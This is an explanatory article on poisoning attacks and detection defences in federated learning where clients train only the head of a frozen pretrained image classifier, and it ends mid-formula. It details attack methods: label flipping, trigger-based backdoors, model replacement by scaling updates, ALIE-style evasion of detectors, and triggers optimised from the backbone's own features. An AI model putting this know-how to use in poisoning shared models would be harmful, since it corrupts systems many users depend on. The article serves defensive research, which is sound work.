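# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning when only the head of a pretrained model is trained

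## What is head-only federated fine-tuning, and who might attack it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, *Back to the Drawing Board*, 2021). A central server sends out the model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines the results. Because the data never leave the clients, the server cannot inspect the examples behind any contribution. A dishonest client can exploit this to corrupt the shared model, an attack researchers call poisoning.

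### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, FedAvg (short for federated averaging). Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current model, $\theta_t$. Client $k$ trains it for a while by stochastic gradient descent, which means many small corrections to the parameters, each computed from a batch of the client's examples. It then returns its own version, $\theta_t^k$. The server averages what it receives:

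$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_t^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$. The difference $\Delta_k = \theta_t^k - \theta_t$ is the client's update, so the same rule can also take the form $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$. Nothing in it limits how large $\Delta_k$ may be. A client that claims twice as many examples also gets twice the weight, and a server that never sees the data has no direct way to check the claim.

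### Training only the head

An image classifier has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone $f$ turns an input $x$ into an embedding $h = f(x)$, a long vector of features. The head computes one score per class, $Wh + b$, where $W$ has a row of weights for each class and $b$ has one number for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In head-only federated fine-tuning, the backbone is pretrained on a large dataset and stays frozen, while clients train and return only $W$ and $b$. Yan, Yang and Du (2025), who built the *FedRACE* defence for this design, call freezing the backbone a widely adopted strategy.

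The most obvious reason to train only the head is that clients send much less data. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes a summer-school pipeline in which ten simulated clients learn to sort sketches into ten classes. The backbone, a small image network called MobileNetV4, produces embeddings of 1,280 numbers. The head therefore has 10 × (1,280 + 1) = 12,810 parameters, or 1.32% of the network's 970,762, and a client sends about 50 KiB instead of the 3.70 MiB needed for the full model. This matters because communication is the main bottleneck in federated training on phones, where McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less.

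Training only the head also reduces computation. A frozen backbone gives the same embedding for the same image every time, so Perifanis and Pavlidis computed all the embeddings once and trained the head on the stored vectors. Fifty rounds across ten clients then took 12.55 seconds, while a single pass of centralized training through the whole network had taken nearly four minutes, though over about three times as many images. The head had started from a model that was already good at the task, and the federated stage added little accuracy. It raised accuracy on the clients' own training data from 90.34% to 91.49% and left it at about 97.6% on a general evaluation set.

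### Clients whose data differ

The other usual argument for a pretrained backbone is that it makes training more stable when clients hold different data. Textbook training assumes IID (independent and identically distributed) data, which here would mean that every client's examples look like a random sample of the whole. Real clients' data are non-IID because, for example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food.

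To study this, researchers usually take a public dataset and divide it unevenly among clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one. They wrote this as $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow it. Every client has the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Perifanis and Pavlidis used $\alpha = 0.35$, after giving every client between five and ten classes with at least 20 drawings in each. Suns made up 35% of one client's drawings and smiley faces 39% of another's, while several clients had only the minimum 20 drawings in some classes.

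This kind of skew lowers accuracy. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), where clients trained the whole model, accuracy was 68.3% on IID data, 63.8% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 43.1% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Retraining just the head on 200 balanced examples raised the last figure to 53.3%. A good part of the loss therefore came from the head, which is the only part that head-only clients train.

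Starting from a pretrained model does help. In *Initialization Matters*, Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) again trained the whole model, on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Pretraining raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.3% on non-IID data and from 75.6% to 79.7% on IID data, cutting the gap between the two settings from 12 points to 2.4. When only the head is trained, a large gap can remain. In *OvA-LP*, Park, Yeo and Lee (2025) trained only heads on a frozen image encoder, with 100 clients and extreme splits, one of which gave each client a single class. An ordinary softmax head kept 56.3% of the accuracy it reached on IID data. Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class raised this to 95.4%. Honest clients' heads can evidently drift far apart even when they share a backbone, and in their conference slides for *FedRACE*, Du, Yan and Yang give this drift as a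 reason why honest and malicious clients are hard to tell apart.

### What an attacker controls and what the server sees

An attacker either registers fake clients or takes over legitimate ones, according to *CARVY-FL* (2026), a proposal for robust voting in federated learning. Either way, the attacker controls the client's examples, their labels, the local training and the head that the client submits. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) adds the standard assumptions that malicious clients may coordinate, that they may know the current global model, and that the server is honest.

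Head-only training prevents an attacker from changing anyone else's backbone. A client can tamper with its own copy, but only $W$ and $b$ enter the average. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that an attacker can therefore exploit only features the frozen backbone already computes.

The server receives each client's head and sample count, but it cannot observe the images, the labels or the training. Because it also has the backbone, it can compare the heads with one another and, if it has a few examples of its own, run any client's head on them. A detector is limited to this information. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server, would prevent even these checks.

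Most defences also assume an honest majority. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, Shome and Eiers require $f < n/2$, because a malicious majority would define what looks normal. *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lists the conditions for seventeen defences, and sixteen of them need a bound at least this strict. The exception is FLTrust, which relies on a root dataset, a small, clean, labelled dataset that the server holds as a reference. Some of the other defences need a much stricter bound. With 25 clients, Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, allows for 11 malicious clients, while Bulyan, which adds a second filtering step to Krum, allows for five.

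Most of the clients in each round have to be honest, and an honest majority in the whole population doesn't guarantee this. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, half or more of the ten will be malicious in about 15% of rounds.

It is unclear whether attackers are ever that numerous. Gboard has roughly a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of the clients would control 250 million phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such assumptions unrealistic. They also think manipulated updates are unlikely in small federations of banks or hospitals, where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. But three compromised members would make up 30% of a federation of ten.

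### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from attacks that change its answers on a few chosen inputs. The federated-learning literature mostly calls the first kind untargeted and the second targeted.

Researchers disagree about how serious a threat untargeted poisoning is. *CARVY-FL* treats it as relatively easy to notice, since it lowers accuracy on clean data, and considers backdoors more serious. Shejwalkar and colleagues study untargeted attacks because these can affect many users and go undetected for a long time. They add that, for detection, an untargeted attack is no different from a system failure that corrupts an update. A detector can therefore be right to flag a client whose update was corrupted by a failure rather than an attack.

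In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, relabelling examples of a source class as a target class, and then trains as instructed. In the sketch experiment, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) points out that this requires no knowledge of the model, but also cites evidence that averaging with other clients may dilute the effect. Label flipping is usually targeted, but an attacker can also assign labels at random to lower overall accuracy.

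A backdoor attack trains the head to respond to a trigger. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, malicious clients stamped a white 32-pixel pattern in the bottom-right corner of 20% of their training drawings, none of which showed donuts, and relabeled those drawings as donuts. A head that learns the association predicts "donut" whenever the pattern appears and otherwise behaves much as before, so an ordinary accuracy test shows little sign of the attack.

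In both of these attacks, the client runs the prescribed training but on bad data. A malicious client can also write its update directly, which researchers call model poisoning. The simplest version reverses the sign of an honest update. Another version, model replacement, takes advantage of how FedAvg averages updates. Suppose $n$ clients have equal weight and the honest ones have nearly stopped changing the head. To move the global head from $\theta_t$ to $\theta^*$, an attacker submits the update $n(\theta^* - \theta_t)$. The server divides by $n$ when it averages, so the new head is close to $\theta^*$.

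An update that large is easy to spot, so other attacks use smaller ones. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates at every coordinate and keeps the malicious values within a plausible range. Attackers can also combine the two routes, for example by training on triggered images and then scaling up the resulting update. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested only poisoned data, with malicious clients that otherwise followed the protocol. They also observe that most published findings on poisoning come from experiments in which clients trained the full model, often from scratch.

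### Detecting clients or limiting their influence

In detection, the server flags particular clients as malicious, leaves their heads out of the average and can bar them from later rounds. Robust aggregation limits the harm malicious clients can do without identifying them. The coordinate-wise median, for instance, replaces the average of each weight with the middle value among the clients, so one extreme value does little harm. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish these two kinds of defence, but some methods fall in between. CRAFT, proposed by Shome and Eiers, gives every client a trust weight that shrinks with its distance from the majority, and then takes a weighted median. Flagging clients from these trust weights would still require choosing a cut-off.

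The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients that it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the detector flags 18 of them and four of the 80 honest clients. Its TPR is 18/20, or 90%, and its FPR is 4/80, or 5%.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs that the trained model assigns to the class the attacker wants. If the model classifies 30 of 1,000 triggered images as donuts, as the attacker intended, the ASR is 3%. For label flipping, Perifanis and Pavlidis counted how many of 500 clean circles the model classified as donuts. For the backdoor, they added the trigger to 4,500 drawings of other things and counted how many the model classified as donuts. With no malicious clients, the two rates were still 0.60% and 0.42%, so an ASR means little until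 one subtracts this background rate. A low ASR also doesn't prove that a detector works, because the attack may have been too weak to matter, or a robust average may have suppressed it while the detector flagged nobody.

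## How much damage can poisoned clients do when the backbone is frozen?

A trigger, such as a white mark in the corner of a drawing, shifts the embedding that the backbone produces from $h$ to $h + d$. Because the backbone is frozen, $d$ is fixed for each image, and a malicious client can only change how the head responds to that shift.

### When a linear head can carry a backdoor

Call the true class $y$ and the attacker's target $t$. The head scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is that class's row of $W$. On the clean image, the true class leads the target by a margin of $(w_y - w_t)\cdot h + b_y - b_t$. The trigger adds $w_y \cdot d$ to one score and $w_t \cdot d$ to the other, so the target overtakes the true class only if

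$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot d \;>\; (w_y - w_t)\cdot h + b_y - b_t.$$

The trigger has to raise the target's score relative to the true class's score by more than the clean margin. For the model to output $t$, the target's score must also be higher than every other class's.

Suppose embeddings have three features. The row for "star" is $(2, 0, 0)$, the row for "donut" is $(0, 2, 0)$, and the biases are zero. A drawing of a star with embedding $(3, 1, 0)$ scores 6 as a star and 2 as a donut, a margin of 4. The trigger moves the third feature slightly, so $d = (0, 0, 0.5)$. Neither row uses that feature, so the prediction stays the same. To make the trigger work, the attacker must make the donut row's third weight exceed the star row's by more than $4/0.5 = 8$, which is four times the largest weight in the head. If the backbone responded more strongly to the trigger, with $d = (0, 0, 4)$, a gap of just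 over 1 would be enough.

Averaging dilutes malicious updates, so attackers have to submit larger ones. If malicious clients have 30% of the averaging weight and honest clients don't change the head's weights on the third feature, the malicious heads need a gap of about 27 to produce a gap of 8 in the averaged head in a single round. With a smaller gap, they have to build up to 8 over many rounds.

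Honest clients' updates may not undo the attack. For each training example, the gradient for row $c$ is $(p_c - 1)h$ if $c$ is the labelled class and $p_c h$ if it isn't, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability. An image whose third feature is zero therefore contributes no gradient to the weights on that feature, so honest clients with only such images never correct them. In real embeddings, clean images may also vary along $d$. If they do, raising the target's weights in that direction misclassifies some of them, and honest training counteracts the increase.

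### Does freezing help or hinder the attacker?

Perifanis and Pavlidis argue that freezing the backbone hinders the attacker. When clients train the whole network, the convolutional layers can learn a dedicated detector for the trigger, which makes $d$ larger. An attacker who trains only the head is limited to the $d$ that the backbone produces.

Comparison with whole-model training suggests that freezing the backbone matters a good deal. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), one malicious client among 100 took part in every tenth round. It stamped a 3 × 3 pattern on half of its images, or 0.55% of all the training data. After 1,000 rounds of FedAvg on CIFAR-10, ASR was 89.2% for ResNet-18, a common image network. In the head-only sketch experiment, one malicious client among ten put the trigger on 2.0% of all the training drawings, and ASR reached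 only 0.73%, barely above the background rate. However, the tasks differ, and the sketch experiment lasted only 50 rounds.

In their slides for *FedRACE*, Yan and colleagues say that freezing the backbone creates a new risk because it puts all clients in the same feature space, so a malicious client's backdoor can spread to everyone. Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary FedAvg also sends every client the same model. Freezing differs in that it keeps the features fixed, so a given triggered image has the same embedding on every device and in every round. Malicious clients therefore always push the head in the same direction, and honest clients can't alter the features on which the trigger depends. An attacker who has the backbone can also measure $d$ before joining the federation.

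These two views are compatible. Freezing can make a backdoor harder to create but easier to maintain once it exists. Running the same attack with and without freezing would show which effect is larger. Perifanis and Pavlidis attacked only the frozen version and left partial training of the backbone to future work, and the *FedRACE* slides state the risk without a comparison to training the whole model.

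### Label flipping and backdoors in the sketch experiment

The most detailed head-only results come from Perifanis and Pavlidis's *Federated Art Chase*. They took a MobileNetV4 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned the whole model centrally on 40,000 sketches from the Quick, Draw! dataset, and then froze the backbone. All ten clients took part in each of the 50 federated rounds. For each attack, they ran training separately with zero, one, three, five and ten malicious clients, picked at random each time. Only one of the malicious clients in the three-client run was also malicious in the five-client run.

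Their final results under FedAvg are below. Relabelled circles are given as a share of all circles in the clients' training data, and triggered drawings as a share of all training drawings.

| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Label-flipping ASR | Accuracy after label flipping | Drawings triggered | Backdoor ASR | Accuracy after backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.60% | 97.62% | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
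| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.60% | 97.64% | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.60% | 96.48% | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.60% | 97.68% | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.80% | 87.92% | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

Label flipping did some harm with three malicious clients and none with five, even though the five had 50.1% of the FedAvg weight. This happened because clients held different mixes of classes. The group of three happened to have 888 of the 1,381 training circles, while the group of five had only 296 (second column).

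Suppose a fraction $r$ of all circles are labeled "donut", and their embeddings do not distinguish them from the other circles. If the head assigns every circle a donut probability of $p$, its average loss on them is $-r\ln p - (1-r)\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = r$. The head therefore predicts "donut" only when $r$ exceeds one half. FedAvg does not minimize the pooled loss exactly, but Perifanis and Pavlidis expect it to come close when the backbone is frozen.

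After 50 rounds with 64.3% of the circles relabelled, the model misclassified only 63 of the 500 test circles, although by this reasoning most of them should eventually flip. ASR was still rising slowly, from 11.8% at round 40 to 12.6% at round 50. The test may also have understated the effect, because the model had already trained on 403 of those 500 circles during the central stage, which may have made them harder to flip. The clients' drawings, by contrast, were difficult for the starting model. When all ten clients were malicious, no correctly labelled circles remained in the federation, and ASR passed 80% by round 7.

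The number of malicious clients is a poor guide to the harm from label flipping. If one hospital has most of a federation's cases of a rare disease, that hospital alone could corrupt the class by flipping its labels. A detector that catches most of the attackers may therefore still miss the one that does the most harm.

The backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) rose steadily with the amount of triggered data. Honest clients have correctly labelled circles that contradict the flipped ones, but no correctly labelled drawings with the trigger to directly counter the backdoor. The main obstacle is the frozen backbone. Even with all ten clients malicious and every triggered training drawing labelled "donut", the model classified only 54.7% of triggered test drawings as donuts, and it took 38 rounds to reach 50%. More training would probably have strengthened the attack, since ASR with five malicious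 clients rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds.

An accuracy test would hardly have revealed any of this. With ten malicious clients, accuracy fell to 95.88% at round 10, then recovered to 96.84% as the head learned to distinguish triggered drawings from clean ones, leaving a final drop of 0.8 points. Successful label flipping is easier to notice. Circles make up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying nearly all of them lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

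Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Their attackers did not enlarge their updates or adapt to a defence, and a more capable attacker could probably do more damage. But the server had no protection in these runs. With FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on the server's root dataset, the attack success rate for five malicious clients fell from 31.3% to 4.0%.

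### Triggers made from features the backbone already computes

A corner patch is a poor choice of trigger if the backbone hardly responds to it. In *Let's focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker chooses a better one. Clients trained only the head, a small multi-layer classifier rather than a linear one, on top of a frozen ResNet-18 backbone. One client in ten was malicious, and the poisoning rate was 1%. The server used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike.

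Across four image datasets, four conventional kinds of trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% to 4.8%, which is consistent with the 0.73% from one malicious client in the sketch experiment. A trigger that the attacker optimized during training reached 10% to 31%. The researchers designed their own triggers to contain features of the target class and placed them over the part of the image that most influenced the prediction. These triggers reached 68.5% on traffic signs and 91.1% on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

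The trigger's content and placement both mattered. In another test with a poisoning rate of 30%, triggers with target-class features in a fixed corner reached 8% to 32%. Also obscuring the original object with noise raised this to between 23% and 40%, and placing the trigger over the object raised it to between 72% and 91%. This may be because target-class features increase the left-hand side of the inequality for a linear head, while covering the object reduces the margin on the right.

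Such a trigger might work without any poisoning. In the three-feature example, a patch that hides part of the star and adds some roundness could give $d = (-1.5, 1.5, 0)$. The unpoisoned head would then score the drawing 5 as a donut and 3 as a star. The patched drawing would be an ordinary adversarial input, a manipulated image that fools a normal model, and excluding malicious clients would not stop it.

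Several results suggest that poisoning did not cause all of the measured attack success rate (ASR). When one client in 100 was malicious instead of one in ten, ASR fell by at most five points and stayed above 60%. It also fell by only about 5% on average when the attacker left halfway through training. On CIFAR-10, ASR stayed at 91.1% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 30%. On traffic signs, however, ASR approached 100% when half the clients were malicious, so poisoning did contribute something. It is hard to tell how much, because Arazzi and colleagues list no ASR for an unpoisoned model in their main results.

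The attack also assumes a well-informed attacker. Half of each training set served as public data for pretraining the backbone, and the attacker could use all of it to build triggers. The researchers describe this as a worst case. Making the triggers less visible weakened the attack only a little, with ASR still between 68% and 82%. More uneven client data made the attack stronger. On house numbers, ASR rose from 74.4% at a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 85% at 0.2, because fewer honest clients had examples of the target class.

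Attackers can also use semantic triggers, which are natural features of a scene, such as sunglasses. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested these with two malicious clients among eight, but trained the whole model. In one task, recognizing hair colour, the attackers added sunglasses to some faces and labelled them "black hair". With plain backdoor training under FedAvg, ASR was 77.2% for ResNet-18 and 91.6% for the older, larger VGG-16. In the other task, a small blue cap above a stop sign made VGG-16 misread the sign in 96.6% of cases.

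Their improved attack, SABLE, raised these figures to 81.3%, 91.7% and 100%, partly by training the backbone to push the embeddings of clean and triggered images apart. This part of the attack would achieve nothing in head-only training, because changing $W$ and $b$ cannot move an embedding. The plain version could still work if sunglasses already shift the embedding far enough. Sunglasses probably do change the embeddings from a backbone pretrained on photographs, but Herath and colleagues did not test a frozen one. A natural trigger can also appear in honest clients' data. If those clients have correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, training on them counteracts the backdoor, much as honest clients' circles counteract label flipping.

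*FedRACE*, whose clients train a small projection layer as well as a head on frozen features, provides some direct evidence. Yan and colleagues report that targeted attacks kept an attack success rate of up to 40% under two competing defences, FLAIR and FedRoLA. This shows that serious backdoors are possible on frozen features, but the slides do not describe the triggers, so it is unclear which kind was responsible.

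### Backdoors in the head and in the backbone

If backdoors sit mainly in the head, head-only training shares the dangerous part of the model. In *FL-PLAS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested where backdoors sit using two small networks trained on handwritten digits, one clean and one with a backdoor. They recombined the networks' feature extractors, which correspond to the backbone, with their classifiers, which correspond to the head. Whichever extractor they used, networks with the backdoored classifier put every triggered image in the target class, while those with the clean classifier put 10% there, about the share of digits that belong to that class anyway.

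The FL-PLAS defence builds on this result. Clients train the whole model but send only the extractor to the server, and each client keeps its own classifier. With 90% of clients malicious, FL-PLAS cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a patch trigger on honest clients' models from 35% under FedAvg to 5% on CIFAR-10, and from 49% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The ASR of an attack that relabelled green cars as birds fell from 46% to 0.4%.

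Qin and colleagues had already found the same pattern in personalized federated learning, where each client has a somewhat different model. They also trained whole models, and tested six personalization methods against four kinds of trigger. FedRep, which shares the extractor and keeps each client's linear head private, kept ASR below 20% for the most effective trigger and below 10% for the rest. Methods that shared the full model gave no lasting protection.

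Head-only training reverses this arrangement by freezing the extractor and sharing the head. Keeping the heads private would stop a backdoor from spreading through them, but it would also end the collaboration, because clients share nothing else.

The backdoor can also extend to the extractor. Qin and colleagues found that the extractor shared by FedRep clients put most triggered images in a cluster of their own, so it had learned the trigger. They then took backdoored models trained with ordinary FedAvg, froze the extractors and had each client train a new head on its own data. On a small convolutional network, this reduced ASR from about 77% to between 6% and 14%, depending on the trigger. On ResNet-18, ASR fell from 89–98% to 39–47%. Continuing to train the old head barely helped.

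Honest clients trained their new heads without the trigger, so on ResNet-18 the extractor must have been moving triggered images towards the target class. The attacker had trained it to produce a $d$ that satisfies the inequality for any head that can recognize the target.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues fit this better than their results from recombined networks. When clients shared twelve layers of a CIFAR-10 model instead of eleven, with the classifier still private, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.9% to 36.9%. An attack that relabelled rare images (southwest-facing aircraft) as trucks still reached an ASR of 47% against FL-PLAS. The digit network also had only four layers, two of which formed the classifier, so its classifier made up much more of the model than a linear head does.

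### Backbones compromised before training begins

Clients can't plant a backdoor in a frozen backbone, but they also can't remove one that is already there. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of large pretrained models in federated systems, warns that backdoors planted during pretraining can persist through later adaptation. If one does persist, the final model is vulnerable even if every client is honest.

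Qin and colleagues had each client train a new head on a frozen, backdoored extractor, which is head-only training without the federation. The attack success rate was 39% to 47% on ResNet-18, so a compromised backbone can do serious damage even when the heads are trained honestly, though the much lower rates on the small network show that this doesn't always happen. An attacker who controlled the pretraining might achieve a higher rate, since these extractors acquired their backdoor from a single malicious client.

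A compromised model can also do harm when it isn't the backbone. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack in which such a model generates synthetic training data containing a backdoor. Clients' models learn the backdoor from these data before federated training starts, and it persists through later rounds even though the attacker no longer takes part. Honest clients later train their models on clean data, which might weaken the backdoor.

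If a frozen backbone contains a backdoor, training on clean data can change only how the head responds to the compromised features. Honest clients have little reason to change that response, because their images do not contain the trigger and their training loss looks normal. A detector is right not to flag these clients, since their updates are honest. Excluding clients would leave the backdoor in place, so a server that suspects the backbone has to test or replace it.

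## What traces does poisoning leave in the weights of the head?

Label flipping and backdoors both train the head on wrong labels. The server never sees those labels, but it receives the resulting weights, and a wrong label changes the weights in a predictable way. When the attacker relabels examples from one class as another, the change falls on the two rows of $W$ and two entries of $b$ for the source and target classes.

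### One example with a wrong label

Take a training example with embedding $h$ and label $y$. Its scores are $z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$ and its softmax probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, which grows as the head gives the labelled class a lower probability. In terms of the scores, the loss is

$$L = \ln\Big(\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - z_y.$$

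Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_c$ gives $p_c$. The second term adds $-1$ if $c$ is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. The chain rule then gives the row gradient used earlier for backdoors, and its counterpart for the bias:

$$\nabla_{w_c}L = (p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c])\,h, \qquad \nabla_{b_c}L = p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

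Suppose a head with three classes gives an image the probabilities $(0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$, and class 1 is correct. An honest client labels the image as class 1, and a malicious client relabels it as class 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bias gradient, honest label | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Bias gradient, flipped label | 0.90 | −0.92 | 0.02 |

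The gradient for each row of weights is its entry in the table times $h$. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the honest label moves row 1 slightly towards $h$. The flipped label moves row 1 away from $h$ nine times as far and moves row 2 towards $h$. Row 3 moves slightly away from $h$ by the same amount with either label. Whatever the head predicts, flipping the label changes the first two entries by exactly 1, raising the first and lowering the second.

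The flipped label stands out here because the head was already right, so the honest client had little to correct. Once the attack succeeds, the honest clients make the large changes instead. If a poisoned head gives the same image $(0.05, 0.93, 0.02)$, the flipped label produces $(0.05, -0.07, 0.02)$ and the honest label $(-0.95, 0.93, 0.02)$. The same two rows differ in both cases, so large rows show which classes the clients disagree about, but not which clients are malicious.

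An honest client's gradient can also have large rows when the head misclassifies its data. In a head-only test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, an honest client took one training step on five drawings, including a circle that the head confidently took for a donut. The gradient rows for "circle" and "donut" had lengths of 12.89 and 12.90, although the client had no donuts. The signs help in this case, because correcting the mistake pushes both rows the opposite way from relabelling circles as donuts. They don't help when an honest client has a donut that the head takes for a circle. The gradient is then positive for "circle" and negative for "donut", as it would be for a circle relabelled as a donut, and the donut's embedding probably resembles a circle's. The server could hardly tell the two apart from the gradient alone.

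### From one example to a client's update

A client's gradient is the average of the gradients on its examples. Its bias entry for class $c$ is therefore the average probability the head assigns to $c$ on the client's data, minus the share of that data the client has labelled $c$. If the client flips the labels of a share $s$ of its examples from a source class to a target class, the source class's bias entry rises by $s$ and the target class's falls by $s$. The flip also adds $s$ times the average embedding of the flipped images to the source class's row of the weight gradient and subtracts it from the target class's row.

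The biases alone therefore reveal a lot about the labels. In the same five-drawing test, a server that picked the five most negative bias entries recovered four of the client's five labels. It missed "line" because the head gave the client's triangle a very high probability of being a line, which cancelled the effect of the real line.

These relations are exact for one step of plain gradient descent, but clients usually take many steps, and the head changes along the way. In the sketch federation, each client trained for one epoch with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step is about equally long for every parameter. The disputed rows would therefore stand out less by their length, though their direction should be better preserved.

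### Three early detectors

Tolpegin (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, took only the parameters of the source class's output from each client's update and reduced them to a point on a plane using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In these experiments, where clients trained the whole model, the malicious clients formed a cluster visibly separate from the honest one. The server would exclude the updates that differed from the majority. This doesn't require knowing the target class, but if the source class is also unknown, the server has to repeat the analysis for every class. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, object that the tests covered only IID data and simple networks.

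*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) uses the whole last layer, so it does not have to guess the source class. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' last-layer gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. PCA then compresses each client's list of similarities to a vector of two numbers. The server takes the median of these vectors as a centre, rather than clustering them, and measures how closely each client's vector points in the centre's direction. It adds up the results over the rounds. Clients whose totals fall in the lowest quarter get no weight in the average, and the rest get weights that increase with their totals.

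FL-Defender was tested on whole models, with up to four malicious clients among 20. On CIFAR-10, where the attackers relabelled dogs as cats, four attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) under FedAvg from 15.6% to 33.6% on IID data and from 14.9% to 29.6% on non-IID data. FL-Defender held it to 15.0% and 16.6%, close to the rate at which an unpoisoned model confuses dogs with cats. On film reviews, where the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative, FL-Defender lowered ASR from 54.0% to 13.6%, also about the rate for an unpoisoned model.

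The cut at the lowest quarter removes all weight from five of the 20 clients, whatever they have done. Even if these include all four attackers, one is honest, and with no attackers all five are. The loss hardly affected accuracy in these tests. Without an attack, FL-Defender was 0.1 points below FedAvg on IID data and 0.9 points below on non-IID data. The loss would matter more if only the clients in the lowest quarter had examples of some class.

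LFighter, the detector that Jebreel and colleagues proposed, returns to the source and target rows. To justify this, they had one client train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, first honestly and then with cats relabelled as dogs, and compared the two gradients:

| Part of the gradient | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
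| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

Across all 11 million of the model's parameters, the poisoned gradient was almost identical to the honest one. But in the two rows involved in the attack, it was nearly three times as long and pointed in a largely opposite direction.

To find these rows, the server adds up the length of each row's gradient over all clients and picks the two rows with the largest totals. It then splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. To score a group, the server finds the largest angle between each client and any other in the group, averages these angles, and multiplies the average by the group's share of all clients. It treats the group with the lower score as malicious and drops it. Suppose 14 honest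 clients have an average angle of 110° and six attackers have an average of 40°. The scores are 0.7 × 110 = 77 and 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the server drops the attackers. The rule assumes that attackers are fewer than honest clients, or more alike because they share a goal, or both.

In whole-model training with 20 clients on IID CIFAR-10 data, LFighter removed every attacker and kept every honest client, even when half the clients were malicious. On mildly non-IID data ($\alpha = 1$), it also outperformed the other defences and kept accuracy on the source class much steadier during training. With half the clients malicious, the standard deviation of that accuracy was 17% of its mean, compared with 38% under FedAvg. However, LFighter always splits the clients into two groups and drops one, so in a round without attackers it drops honest clients. A client alone in its group scores zero because there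 is no other client to form an angle with, so LFighter is sure to drop a single unusual client.

### FedTrident

Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, refined the same idea for cars that jointly learn to classify road surfaces. A malicious car might relabel wet roads as dry, which is more dangerous than the reverse. LFighter picks the two suspicious rows by length alone, whereas FedTrident also considers how much the clients disagree. The score of row $l$ is

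$$S_l = \Big(\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l}\rVert\Big)(1 + I_l),$$

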